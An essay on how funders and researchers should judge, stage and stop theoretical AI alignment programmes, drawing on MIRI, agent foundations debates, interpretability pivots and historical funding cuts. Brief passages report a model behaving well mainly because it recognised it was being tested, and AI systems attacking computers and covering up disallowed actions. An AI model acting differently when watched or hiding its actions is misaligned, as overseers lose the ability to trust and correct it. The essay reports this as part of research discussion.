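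The verdict on progress has held up less well than the verdict on relevance. The reviewers were probably right that "Inductive Coherence" and "Asymptotic Convergence" were modest papers, and Soares agreed. But the funder used those papers to estimate how much MIRI had achieved, although their main value was in leading to a result that almost none of the reviewers had seen. Open Philanthropy limited the damage by making a small grant for one year, which let it change its mind easily. It could have done better by waiting a few weeks for the logical induction paper, which appeared in September 2016, the same month MIRI announced the grant. Two or three outside reviewers could then have read it together with the papers that led to it.

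## When does a demand for empirical results come too early?

Funders sometimes can't tell from the papers whether a theory bears on their question, as happened with MIRI. Asking the theorists for an experiment at that point can be a mistake, because researchers change what they work on when someone sets a date for results, and an early test may be too crude to distinguish a sound programme from an unsound one.

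### What early tests can damage

Researchers under empirical pressure may swap their question for one that today's systems can answer. *The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a critique of recent changes in mechanistic interpretability, describes how this could happen without anyone choosing it. Its author imagines two scoreboards, one for understanding how a model works and one for improving some metric, such as how rarely the model deceives people. Reviewers compare the results of studying a model's internals with those of easier methods that ignore the internals. Projects survive if they improve the metric, and people stop asking separately what anyone learned about the model. The author gives only one worked example, so the paper does more to warn of this shift than to show that it occurs.

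Early testing can also commit researchers to concepts chosen before anyone understands the subject. *Mech interp lacks good paradigms* includes a joke about investigators who have never heard of entropy. They find a quantity that rises when a system gets warmer, but also when two gases mix, and conclude that it must have two unrelated functions. The same article mentions a thought experiment about applying neuroscientists' methods to a microprocessor. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording actually did this in 2017 with a simulated chip that ran old video games. They disabled its transistors one at a time and found some that were needed to run Donkey Kong but not the other games. These transistors perform simple operations that aren't specific to Donkey Kong, so calling them "Donkey Kong transistors" would be misleading. The measurements were accurate, but more of them would not have supplied the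 missing concepts.

Finally, a weak first test can end a sound line of work. Nick Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this happened to the study of individual neurons in artificial networks. Cammarata and other early researchers examined an image-recognition network called InceptionV1 and could interpret almost none of the neurons in its last layer. Much of the field concluded that networks save space by packing unrelated concepts into the same neurons. Many researchers stopped trying to interpret neurons directly and trained second networks, called sparse autoencoders, to separate the concepts.

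Cammarata now blames that network's design and the weak tools of the time. In a network with newer design features but the same size and training data, 99–100% of the last-layer neurons are easy to interpret. In 2023, a project that Cammarata started at OpenAI counted about 1.7% of a language model's neurons as interpretable. In a preliminary audit of a recent model, Qwen3-32B, roughly 90% of neurons had one main job. One tool's results had indicated that a neuron for the *Titanic* also had unrelated jobs. Those results were based only on earlier words, so they didn't show that the neuron often fires when the next word will be "boat".

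Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, calls this a working hypothesis. The percentages depend on what counts as one job, and the two language-model figures come from different models as well as different tools. testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, praises Goodfire's work but points out that the leading companies keep their models' designs secret, so nobody outside those companies knows whether the work applies to them. If Cammarata is right, though, the field took a detour of several years because people blamed the networks when their tools failed.

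### How untested theory drifts

Asking for empirical results too late is at least as serious a danger as asking too early. Any theory about the world rests on modelling assumptions, and a proof only establishes what follows from them. Suppose a theory needs ten assumptions, and each independently has a 90% chance of being close enough to the truth. The chance that all ten hold is $0.9^{10}$, or about 35%. Proving more theorems from the same assumptions doesn't raise that figure. An experiment might reveal which assumption is false. Without one, the researchers keep proving correct theorems and have no reason to suspect that an assumption is wrong.

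Even researchers who run experiments every day can lose direction. An interpretability team at Google DeepMind spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, which describe a model's internal activity as a combination of many candidate features, with only a few active at a time. The team kept reducing the error in these descriptions, but nobody knew what an error that was smaller but still not zero implied about the method's usefulness, as Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from the same week, Nanda said he didn't think he had learned much in the first half of 2024.

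The team learned much more once it tried to use sparse autoencoders. It had predicted that a classifier built from a few readable features would cope better with unfamiliar data than an ordinary one, but this was mostly false. Sparse autoencoders were good at suggesting hypotheses nobody had thought of, but simpler methods did better when researchers already knew what they were looking for. The team cut back its work on sparse autoencoders, and doubts it could have reached this conclusion with any confidence without trying to use them. A group that has only definitions and proofs gets even fewer warnings that its approach isn't working.

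Noticing a warning sign may not be enough either. In the discussion under Altair's *Agent foundations*, a critic quotes the alignment theorist John Wentworth as writing that fast progress in theory and slow progress in practice is a potential sign of a theory "coming decoupled from reality". Wentworth thought the gap was still too small to worry about. According to the critic, he later tried and failed to turn the theory into a practical product, and still did not seem very worried. This is an opponent's account, and one failed product proves little. But a theorist who doesn't decide in advance how large a gap would matter can always judge the current one tolerable.

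### Three cuts to research funding

In 1954 researchers from Georgetown University and IBM demonstrated a program that translated Russian sentences using 250 words and six grammar rules. One of the researchers predicted practical systems within about five years. Ten years later the US agencies funding such work asked for a review by the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), chaired by John Pierce of Bell Labs. The committee compared the cost, speed and quality of machine and human translation, and concluded in 1966 that there was "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation". The government, which had spent about $20 million on the field, cut most of the funding, and American research on machine translation stayed small for more than a decade.

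This was a fair verdict on the programs of the day. Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, the field's first full-time researcher, had already explained the main difficulty in 1960. To translate "the box was in the pen", a program has to know that a toy box fits inside a playpen but not inside a writing pen, and nobody knew how to give it that knowledge. The statistical approach that IBM researchers introduced around 1990 learned from millions of pairs of sentences from the Canadian parliament. Researchers in 1966 had neither the digital texts nor the computers for this approach, so more money for hand-written rules would probably not have brought good translation much sooner.

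The committee was too pessimistic about rough translation. In 1970 the US Air Force began using Systran, a descendant of the Georgetown system, for readers who needed only the gist. The committee had also recommended supporting computational linguistics as a science, without judging it by any foreseeable contribution to translation. The agencies acted on the criticism more readily than on this advice, so a fair test of an application also set back the theoretical research behind it.

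The Mansfield Amendment of 1969 forbade the Defense Department to fund research without a direct and apparent relationship to a "specific military function or operation". Senator Mike Mansfield mainly wanted civilian agencies to pay for civilian science. The department's own review found that only a small share of its projects failed the test, and Congress weakened the rule a year later. The National Science Foundation took over some of the work, including a dozen materials research laboratories. Other researchers could keep their grants by describing the same work in more military terms.

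The amendment required a statement of purpose, but researchers can write one whether or not their programme is productive, so we can't judge the research it affected by whether it met that requirement. The amendment may have had a larger indirect effect on AI, because ARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, came to want more definite results. In 1971 ARPA began a five-year programme on speech recognition with a target of 1,000 words and an error rate below 10%. Carnegie Mellon University's Harpy system met the target in 1976, but ARPA didn't fund the planned continuation. Harpy was slow and accepted only a restricted range of sentences. The target had omitted some of what ARPA needed, so meeting it didn't settle what to do next.

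**The Lighthill report, 1973.** Britain's Science Research Council asked James Lighthill, an authority on fluid dynamics, to review AI as an outsider. Lighthill approved of advanced automation and of using computers to study the brain. He thought the work meant to connect the two, mainly building robots, had failed. His main technical objection was that the number of possibilities explodes as problems grow. With ten options at each step, a program has to consider 100,000 sequences to look five steps ahead and $10^{20}$ to look 20 steps ahead. After the report, the council's support for AI shrank to a few universities. The government returned to the subject in 1983 with the £350 million Alvey programme for advanced computing, after Japan announced a large programme of its own.

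Lighthill was right about the combinatorial explosion and that researchers had promised far more than they delivered. But his categories made it hard for the robot builders to succeed, because he counted useful work as automation and work that explained minds as brain research. John McCarthy, one of AI's founders, objected in a 1974 review that Lighthill had left out AI's own subject, the general study of how to solve problems and achieve goals. McCarthy also admitted that many AI papers only announced that a program had done something new, without explaining how.

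Lighthill's verdict on the programs was mostly fair, but he hardly assessed the theory McCarthy had in mind. Geoffrey Hinton, then a student at Edinburgh, later left for the United States after struggling to find funding in Britain, and his work on neural networks helped make modern AI possible. His case is weak evidence against the cuts, since we remember him because neural networks succeeded, and the cuts may also have ended plenty of work that deserved to end.

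In both reviews, the researchers themselves had promised the applications that the reviewers found missing. A theorist who makes such promises to win a grant will have trouble arguing later that applications were the wrong test.

### Should agent foundations run experiments?

Altair has made no such promise for the near future. He writes that being asked about experiments feels like being asked why he hasn't soldered a prototype. He argues that AI reverses the usual order of science, in which people observe a phenomenon and look for the laws behind it. In AI, they already know the underlying laws, such as the mathematics of the learning algorithms, and want to know what phenomena will result, such as how many AI systems will seek power as a means to whatever else they want. The powerful agents Altair cares about don't exist yet and would be deadly by default, and he thinks current models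 don't display what he is trying to understand. Nobody could have worked out chemistry from everyday life, but he doesn't feel short of data about agents because he has spent decades around them.

The critic who raised the selection effect replied that people and current AI models are already suitable test systems. People are generally intelligent and sometimes behave like agents, while current models are somewhat agent-like and very cheap to test. If a theory of agents doesn't help explain either, it is hard to see why it would apply to the first powerful AI systems. The critic added that how far a system behaves like an agent is a factual question. People behave like agents in some respects but not others, and a good theory should predict which.

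Altair's best reply was to a commenter who compared agent foundations to string theory. He said he was not building a theory of idealised superintelligence but wanted one that "can make testable predictions about current and near-future systems". He thereby concedes much of the critics' point about what the theory should cover, which leaves a dispute about timing. The commenter answered that agent foundations has persistently failed to connect its ideal models to real systems, and that this failure had made them doubt the models' relevance.

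Altair's historical examples support him less than he suggests. He notes that cosmologists can never intervene in the universe, and that nuclear physicists got the first reactions and detonations mostly right on the first try. But cosmologists can observe the universe with telescopes, and physicists had spent years measuring how uranium absorbs and releases neutrons before they built a reactor. These cases show that people can sometimes do without a trial run of the dangerous thing itself, provided they have tested many related things.

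Theorists can also learn from observations what they need to explain. Mateusz Bagiński gave the example of Kleiber's law, which states that an animal's energy use grows roughly as its mass to the power 3/4, so an animal 10,000 times heavier uses only about 1,000 times as much energy. Geoffrey West and colleagues later derived the exponent from the geometry of the networks that carry blood and other resources. Without the measurements, they would have had little reason to look for 3/4.

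One participant in the discussion had already tested their own prediction that language models would approximate Solomonoff induction reasonably well without extra training, and reported that they apparently do. Solomonoff induction is an ideal method of prediction that considers every program that could have produced the data so far and gives more weight to shorter ones. The test shows that ideas from the area can yield predictions about current models. But it is weak support for the theory because any very good predictor might do well on the same data, as the participant more or less acknowledged.

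Altair is right that, until he has a claim to test, he would learn little from experiments designed to satisfy a funder. But people and current models are relevant, as the critics say, and he could use both now to check his definitions, even if he has no predictions yet.

### Interpretability changes its aims

Interpretability researchers have plenty of systems to test. Sharkey argued in 2025 that the field already has a paradigm, but also thought that its second wave of shared ideas had recently entered a crisis. One commenter asked Sharkey what anyone should do differently depending on whether the field was pre-paradigmatic. One difference is how researchers should interpret failures. If they still lack the right concepts, a disappointing experiment may reflect how they described the system more than whether they can understand it. If they have a paradigm whose clear predictions keep failing,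 they have a better reason to change course.

In December 2025 a Google DeepMind team announced that over the past year it had moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to solving practical problems where it can measure progress. One example it followed was Anthropic's work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, which misbehaved in 0% of Anthropic's alignment tests, largely because it had become much better at recognising tests. Researchers compared the model's internal activity on two prompts, one about being in a test and one about talking to a real user. When they subtracted the difference from the model's activity, misbehaviour rose to about 8%. They had fixed the test with very little understanding of how the model worked.

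Nanda and colleagues still want researchers to follow their curiosity, but aim to limit this to two weeks, after which the researchers should find an objective task that could confirm the insight. If they can't, they may have one extension. The same article describes a project supervised by Jack Lindsey of Anthropic that might have been stopped under this rule. It began with the vague question "What is the Assistant?", meaning the character that a chatbot plays, and spent a month or two without a clear goal. The researchers then found a pattern in the model's activity that led to testable questions, such as whether strengthening it makes the model harder to misuse. Nanda and his co-authors admit that starting from a measurable task might not have produced these results. They think Lindsey's team could work with more freedom because it had unusually good judgement and early access to new models.

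A year later, Anthropic's interpretability team announced a similar change. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, wrote that the team had shifted from a long-term effort to understand networks fully towards safety work that can be useful immediately or within 6 to 18 months. The team changed mostly because it sees this work as urgent. Newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so anyone who monitors only their written reasoning may miss problems. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up disallowed actions, and investigators want to know what the systems were "thinking". The team still does some basic research on how models think.

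In late 2025, some researchers at OpenAI were still pursuing full understanding of neural networks. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes models trained to work in simpler steps that people can trace. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, a paper on the same work, calls this kind of research a very ambitious bet and concedes that it has so far been less immediately useful. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Gao (2025) gave a personal defence of the bet, arguing that a fix nobody understands may stop working without warning when AI systems change, and that people can measure progress towards full understanding. In 2022, researchers needed more than two dozen attention heads, each with 64 channels, to explain one simple behaviour. The newer work explains behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels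 and neurons. Gao acknowledged this comparison is imperfect because the newer models were built to be simple. A commenter doubted that full understanding is attainable, since no person could hold all the detail of a large model in mind.

Anthropic's decision makes sense if its staff need better monitors within a year, but it is weak evidence about whether full understanding is possible. Cammarata's claim that networks are far more readable than people thought was public by mid-November 2026, a few weeks before the announcement. If the claim holds up, a large team scaled back its attempt at full understanding just as the task was becoming easier. That possibility is a good reason for other groups to keep trying, and for funders not to give every group the same deadline.

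### What makes a test informative

A test is informative only if the theorists say in advance what result they expect, and that result would be unlikely if they were wrong. DeepMind's prediction about unfamiliar data met this standard. The prediction about Solomonoff induction was also made in advance, but it was fairly likely to succeed even without the theory, so its success provided little support.

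The system being tested also has to be the kind the theory describes. Shannon's theory looked much better on deep-space links than on telephone lines because the noise in space matched its assumptions. In *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Ball (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive compared studying alignment in the models of 2023 to learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Even Nanda and colleagues, who want more testing, advise researchers to wait when the best available systems are too limited. Theorists can't use this excuse indefinitely, so a funder should ask them which features a suitable system would have and how to recognise one.

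Failure also has to change the work, as it did when DeepMind's team moved people off sparse autoencoders after its prediction failed. An experiment is a waste of money if the group would respond to any result by adjusting an assumption and carrying on, or if the funder would stop paying whatever the result.

Tests that meet these conditions can still be too early. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of 100 programmes are sound and each costs $1 million a year. After two years, sound programmes pass a test 30% of the time and unsound ones 10%. If the funder stops every programme that fails, 6 sound and 8 unsound ones remain, at a total cost of $200 million. If the funder instead waits until year six, when 80% of sound programmes and still 10% of unsound ones would pass, 16 sound and 8 unsound ones remain, at a total cost of $600 million. Early testing is slightly cheaper if there are always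 more programmes to try, at about $33 million per sound programme kept rather than $38 million. But a field with only five groups would have about one sound programme, and the early test would end it 70% of the time.

Agent foundations is closer to the field with five groups, so funders should be slow to stop a programme there because of one failed experiment. They can still ask for cheaper tests now, such as having rival researchers attack a definition with counterexamples, much as cryptographers attack ciphers. Bagiński described a suitable target for the first real experiment, a surprising theorem about a class of agents that includes people. Psychologists could test it on volunteers without waiting for a more powerful AI system.

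## How should funders and researchers decide to start, continue or stop?

A funder who has read the reviews, looked for early signs and asked for counterexamples still won't know whether a theoretical programme is sound. But most funders can pay for a year or two, look at what the group has done, and then decide whether to fund the rest.

### What a small first grant buys

A first grant pays for research, but it also gives the funder information about the programme and the option to continue if that information is encouraging. An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter.

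Suppose a programme needs $5 million in total, and its results would be worth $30 million to the funder if it is sound. The funder thinks it has a 10% chance of being sound. A single grant for the full amount has an expected value of 0.1 × 30 − 5 = −$2 million, so the funder should refuse.

Now suppose the funder can pay $0.5 million for a first stage and look for early signs of progress before paying the other $4.5 million. Sound programmes show good signs 80% of the time and unsound ones 20%. If $p$ is the chance that the programme is sound, $q$ and $r$ are the chances of good signs from sound and unsound programmes, $V$ is the value of success, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are the costs of the two stages, the staged plan is worth

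$$p\,q\,V - c_1 - \big[p\,q + (1-p)\,r\big]\,c_2 .$$

Here that is 0.08 × 30 − 0.5 − 0.26 × 4.5, or about $0.7 million. The programme is still 90% likely to be unsound, but it is now worth starting, because the funder has about a three-in-four chance of stopping after spending a tenth of the money.

The answer changes if the signs are unreliable or time is short. The table gives each plan's value, in millions of dollars, for a programme with a 10% chance of being sound and one with a 30% chance.

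| | 10%: one grant | 10%: staged | 30%: one grant | 30%: staged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable signs, no deadline | −2.0 | 0.7 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Unreliable signs | −2.0 | −0.5 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Reliable signs, near deadline | −2.0 | 0.0 | 4.0 | 2.8 |

In the second row, sound programmes show good signs 60% of the time and unsound ones 40%. Good signs then raise a 10% chance that a programme is sound only to 14%, which isn't enough to justify the second payment, so the funder would stop whatever the signs and the first grant is a loss. If the initial chance is 30%, even bad signs leave it at 22%, so the funder would continue either way and gains nothing from the review.

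In the third row, the results are useful only before a certain date, and waiting for the review makes 30% of sound programmes miss that date. In this case, a funder who thinks the programme has a 30% chance should fund all of it up front.

Funders can avoid some of this delay by deciding on renewal about six months before the first grant runs out. That costs six months of salaries for groups they end up stopping, but without an early decision, researchers in good groups lose research time to job applications, as Abram Demski did after leaving MIRI. The first stage must also be long enough for signs to appear. A theorist with one year to impress a funder will probably pick a problem that takes one year. Open Philanthropy's one-year grant to MIRI in 2016 had this weakness.

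### Dividing the work between rivals

A funder with several programmes to choose from also has to decide how widely to spread its money. Kitcher (1990) studied this problem for a community of scientists. If they all join the approach most likely to succeed, the community may do worse than if some work on a less likely one.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that approach A has a 50% chance of success with ten researchers and a 45% chance with seven, because the last three add little. Approach B has a 20% chance with three. If the approaches succeed or fail independently, assigning seven researchers to A and three to B gives a 56% chance that at least one succeeds (1 − 0.55 × 0.8), compared with 50% if all ten work on A.

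Kitcher argued that ambition can produce this split. A researcher who only wants to be on the winning side joins A, but one who wants credit also considers how many people will share it. If a successful group shares the credit equally, each member of A can expect 45% / 7 = 6.4% of the credit for solving the problem, and each member of B can expect 20% / 3 = 6.7%. Michael Strevens argued in 2003 that the priority rule, which gives nearly all the credit to the first person to make a discovery, also encourages a useful spread of methods. Society gains little from a second discovery of the same thing, so the rule rewards people roughly according to what they add.

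Both arguments depend on everyone recognising a success. In a pre-paradigmatic field, members of the smaller school may get credit only from each other, which makes joining it less attractive than the models imply. A funder can offset this by paying for the second approach, but the gain depends on the approaches being independent. If B can work only when A does, the split lowers the chance of success from 50% to 45%. A funder should therefore list the assumptions the two programmes share before paying for the second.

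How widely researchers share results can also affect whether they settle on the better method. In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), Kevin Zollman simulated scientists who repeatedly choose between two methods, testing whichever looks better from their own results and those of the colleagues they are connected to. He found that a community can be more reliable when its members know less about each other's results, although it then takes longer to agree. *Conformity in Scientific Networks* (2018) explains that a run of misleading results sometimes reaches everyone in a fully connected group, and they all give up the better method. In a sparser network, someone usually doesn't see those results and keeps testing the better method.

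Zollman's main example in a 2010 paper was the bacterial theory of ulcers. A 1954 study looked for bacteria in the stomachs of more than a thousand patients and found none. Most researchers then dropped the idea for decades. The lecture slides *Network Models in Philosophy of Science* (2013) summarise the lesson as "More communication is not necessarily better".

That lesson holds only under some conditions. *In Epistemic Networks, is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner, 2016) varies the settings of Zollman's model and finds that limiting communication helps mainly when learning is hard because there are few scientists, each gathers little data, and the two methods are almost equally good. When learning is easier, misleading runs of results are too rare to matter, and well-connected groups learn faster. The paper calls reducing communication "a robustly poor recommendation".

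A small theoretical field looks like the hard case. However, the simulated scientists get a clear success or failure from every trial, and theorists don't. The model is therefore weak support for telling theorists to talk to each other less. Its more robust lesson is that someone should keep working on the less popular approach for a while, which funders can arrange with a grant without restricting communication.

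Resolution, the large new alignment organisation that launched as Sequent, has chosen fast communication. It argues that if superintelligence is a few years away, groups that share ideas every six months will get very few rounds of exchange. It plans a portfolio of theoretical and empirical bets, "all of which could fail", and wants to give its research directors substantial autonomy over direction and hiring so that they don't all converge. This is sensible for people who expect so little time. But the directors all report to one person, and Resolution is starting with one funder, so its bets are less independent than those of separate organisations would be.

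### Four ways to hand out money

**Long grants to people.** In 2011 Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso compared two ways of funding life scientists in the United States. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute appoints people for five years, lets them change direction, is lenient at the first review, and gives those it doesn't renew a couple of years of reduced funding. NIH grants have shorter cycles and fixed project plans. They compared 73 Hughes investigators with 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career awards, weighting the second group so that its earlier careers resembled those of the Hughes investigators.

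The Hughes appointment was associated with about 39% more papers and 96% more papers in the top 1% by citations. The investigators also published 35% more flops, meaning papers cited less than their own least-cited earlier work, which is consistent with taking more risks. They also moved into new topics more often. But the institute chose its investigators and gave them more money, and statistical adjustment can't fully remove either advantage. It also chose people with strong records in an established science. A funder is less able to pick the right people to trust in a field where nobody agrees which results are good.

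Funders usually rely on expert panels for these decisions. Studies of NIH grants suggest that panels are more useful for excluding weak proposals than for choosing among good ones.

**Prizes for stated problems** spare the funder from guessing who will succeed. Some of the better evidence comes from a study by Liam Brunt, Josh Lerner and Tom Nicholas of a century of farm machinery competitions, held by the Royal Agricultural Society of England from 1839. They found that prizes attracted many more entries and probably improved patents, and that medals mattered more than cash.

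Alignment theorists have tried prizes too. In early 2022 the Alignment Research Center, a theory nonprofit, asked for ways to make an AI system report what it knows. It judged proposals mainly by looking for cases in which they would fail. It received 197 proposals and paid $274,000, though nobody solved the problem. Open Philanthropy also gave $75,000 for a contest on designing AI systems that don't resist or seek being shut down, according to Longterm Wiki's *AI Alignment Awards*. Prizes can bring in outsiders cheaply, but the entrants bear the risk, and most of them can't spend three years on a problem in the hope of $20,000. Prizes also work only once somebody has stated the problem.

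**Partial lotteries** choose at random among proposals that pass a basic review. In *Optimal publishing strategies*, Zollman (2009) modelled the related problem of how journals should choose papers. He found that the best policy was to publish few papers, picked at random from those good enough to publish, because this preserves diversity. New Zealand's Health Research Council has used a lottery for some exploratory grants, and 63% of the applicants who answered a survey found it acceptable. There is very little evidence so far on whether lotteries lead to better research.

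Lotteries make the most sense when a funder has many similar proposals and reviewers who can't tell them apart. They are a poor fit for agent foundations. If a field has five groups, only one of which is sound, and a funder funds two at random, the sound group gets nothing 60% of the time.

### How alignment funders choose now

Open Philanthropy, the largest philanthropic funder in the area, spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight projects in 2024, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. Both public and private funders have since expanded a great deal.

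The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) opened the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million from governments, companies and charities. AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* says a first-stage proposal should be relevant, feasible, innovative and actionable, and come from a team that is likely to deliver. Applicants describe the problem in up to 500 words and their deliverables in another 500. Shortlisted applicants spend four weeks improving the full application with a research sponsor, and a panel that doesn't include the sponsors then assesses it. Each funder in the coalition may also score applications by its own criteria, so an unusual idea that one funder rejects may still appeal to another.

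UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports more than 800 applications from 42 countries. AISI shortlisted 101 of them and funded 60, so it rejected most applicants on the basis of their short proposals, which the published timetable allowed one week to assess. A week is enough to check whether a proposal is relevant, but hardly enough to judge whether an unfamiliar definition is a good one.

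The total had grown to £27 million by February 2026, an average of about £450,000 per project, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million of this. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser is one of the fund's advisers. One theoretical grant went to the economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris, who will apply the mathematics of incentives and information to controlling AI systems. Another supports Surya Ganguli and the physicist Eva Silverstein, who are studying a training method that should settle on solutions with known probabilities.

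Projects last one year by default, so most have probably not finished, and it is too early to judge their results. The government announced a second round for summer 2026, but UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now says a similar programme in 2026 is unlikely. Theorists who planned on a renewal will probably have to find other funding, whatever they have achieved.

Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving) took a more opinionated approach. Its *Request for Proposals* (2025) offered roughly $40 million over five months, in grants of $50,000 to $5 million. Applicants began by submitting just 300 words. The request listed 21 research areas, marking some as favourites and others as areas where proposals had to meet a high standard. Open Philanthropy acknowledged that the list leaned towards what its own evaluators knew.

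Open Philanthropy's *TAIS RFP* (2025) gives the details for each area. Open Philanthropy's favourite topic for strong theorists is estimating the probability of rare misbehaviour. If a model does something terrible once in a billion inputs, testing it on a million will almost certainly miss it, so researchers try to calculate the probability from the model's internal workings. Open Philanthropy would like them to start with cases just common enough to check by brute force. Researchers can then find out whether a theory is wrong, which is rarely possible in this field.

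A second theoretical topic is why training leads neural networks to some solutions and not others. Theorists studying this must avoid assumptions that fail in realistic settings and check that counterexamples to their claims are not common among real networks.

Research on the nature of agency, which includes much of agent foundations, is in the high-bar group. Open Philanthropy wrote that such work has had "an intellectual appeal out of proportion to its tractability", and that Open Philanthropy itself may lack the expertise to tell useful proposals from misguided ones. The second reason concerns the funder more than the research. A funder in this position could pay knowledgeable critics to examine a few proposals instead of discouraging applicants. Open Philanthropy also set a high bar for entirely new approaches to aligning superintelligence. It asked for a record of progress in a difficult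 field with limited feedback, but few young researchers can have such a record.

In July 2026 Coefficient Giving committed $160 million to Resolution, more than four times the size of the whole Alignment Project. Coefficient Giving's chief executive called it "our biggest AI technical safety grant yet", according to Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026). Confirmation came six weeks after the first conversation, according to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*. The grant is partly staged, with a base of $108 million and another $52 million that depends on how well Resolution hires and how much computing it needs.

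Those conditions show whether Resolution can spend the money, but not whether its theories are good. The large base may be right with a near deadline, as in the third row of the table. Still, Coefficient Giving could have tied part of the $52 million to results that Resolution named in advance.

Smaller theory groups have other funding options. Schmidt Sciences' *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)* offered either up to $1 million or from $1 million to more than $5 million for projects of one to three years. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind*, open by September, is for founders of ambitious new safety initiatives. Resolution also has a small budget for grants to other groups.

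### Agreeing in advance when to stop

People find it hard to stop a programme they have supported for years, and theorists can always explain why the next year will be different, so it helps to write down at the start what would count as failure. The Alignment Project does this in part. UK AISI's *How to apply* explains that it pays projects monthly in arrears, after they submit reports on their milestones, and that its staff check at the end whether each project met its agreed outcomes. These checks would catch a group that does no work, but they would pass a group that proves four versions of the rock theorem on schedule.

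A better agreement uses milestones that the group itself names, with a date and a probability for each. An invented one, for a group that wants to define what a goal is, might look like this:

| By | Milestone | Group's forecast | What counts as a miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 12 | A definition that excludes rocks and includes people | 70% | A paid critic finds a counterexample that the group can't repair in three months |
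| Month 24 | A proof that a rival group's definition is equivalent, or an example that separates the two | 50% | Neither |
| Month 36 | Someone outside the group needs the definition for a proof | 30% | Nobody does |

The funder can use the forecasts to decide how many missed milestones to allow. If the forecasts are accurate and the milestones are independent, the chance that the group misses all three is 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.7, or about 10%. The chance that it misses at least two is 50%, so a funder who stops after two misses would end half of the programmes whose forecasts were accurate. Stopping after three is more reasonable, although later milestones usually depend on earlier ones, so groups will miss all three somewhat more than 10% of the time.

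A funder should not count a milestone as missed if the group proves that no definition of the proposed type can work, because that result answers the question. A group that discovers a milestone was badly chosen should also be able to replace it without counting it as a miss, provided it does so before the due date and gives a written reason. But if the group replaces every milestone just before it is due, the funder should stop funding the work.

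At each review, the funder has to judge whether the programme is worth its cost and whether something else is worth more. Fischer calls these absolute and comparative pursuit-worthiness. A programme can meet all its milestones and still lose its funding to a better one. The group's record is evidence about its future, but the money already spent is not. The agreement should also name outside events that would end the funding, such as a deadline moving much closer, which led MIRI to close its agent foundations team.

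One objection is that such rules reward safe promises. Researchers who lose their salaries if they miss a target will promise results they are sure to get, or have already proved but not published. The Hughes study supports this objection, since scientists on fixed project plans explored less. Manso had also shown in a theoretical paper that the best contract for encouraging innovation tolerates early failure and rewards long-term success.

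The funder should reward groups for ambitious milestones and accurate forecasts, not for the share of milestones they meet. A group that forecasts three results at 95% and delivers all three has told the funder almost nothing. A milestone with a 30% forecast is a good one if reaching it would change what people in the field do next, and the funder can ask a critic about that before signing. The group will probably miss such a milestone, so the funder shouldn't treat a miss as a broken promise. The funder can also copy the Howard Hughes Medical Institute and pay a year or two of reduced salary to anyone whose funding it ends, so that researchers can admit failure without immediately losing their income.

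This reply doesn't fully answer the objection. Three forecasts are far too few to show whether a group is well calibrated, and a cautious group can put 50% on something it privately considers certain. The rules work best when someone who knows the subject helps choose the milestones. Even so, slightly unambitious milestones are better than having no record, at renewal, of what the group had hoped to do.

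### Whether to stay

Researchers face a similar choice but can't divide a career among many programmes. A funder who backs ten independent programmes, each with a 10% chance of success, has about a 65% chance that at least one succeeds. A theorist who spends a career on one of them has a 10% chance. Work that is best for the field can therefore be a poor choice for the researcher doing it.

In *Dan Braun's Shortform* (2026), Braun complained that "job and funding incentives are biased against research ambition" in AI safety, and thanked people who had taken risks on directions that haven't worked out. Buck Shlegeris replied that it matters whether the attempt looked worthwhile beforehand. He was glad that the Alignment Research Center had tried its theoretical work, but thought mechanistic interpretability had probably been bad for the field overall because of what its researchers could have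 done instead. Both have a point, since researchers deserve credit when a reasonable bet fails, but a bet isn't reasonable just because it took courage.

Personal fit matters a lot in this choice. Someone with unusually good ideas about one approach may do more there than in a more promising area that already has a hundred capable people. The third person on an approach also usually adds more than the hundredth. But people tend to be good at whatever they have practised for five years, so feeling at home in a programme is weak evidence that they should stay. A useful test is whether they would join it today, with their present skills, if they weren't already in it.

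A researcher's career risk depends on what they could do next. A theorist who has proved hard theorems in standard mathematics can take those skills elsewhere, but someone who has mainly learned one group's private vocabulary may struggle. Daniel Murfet gave up a tenured post in pure mathematics to work on alignment, but he already had a reputation that other employers would recognise. Beginners have less protection. Resolution says it pays well above academic and nonprofit norms, but it doesn't currently plan to hire people who still need substantial mentorship, and it worries that recruiting senior researchers may leave fewer people to train them.

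Researchers can also set stopping rules for themselves. They could write down what they expect to understand in two years, how likely they think that is, and what they would do instead, and give the note to a friend who works on something else. If after two years they are explaining why the question was never the right one, they should ask the friend whether the explanation is convincing.
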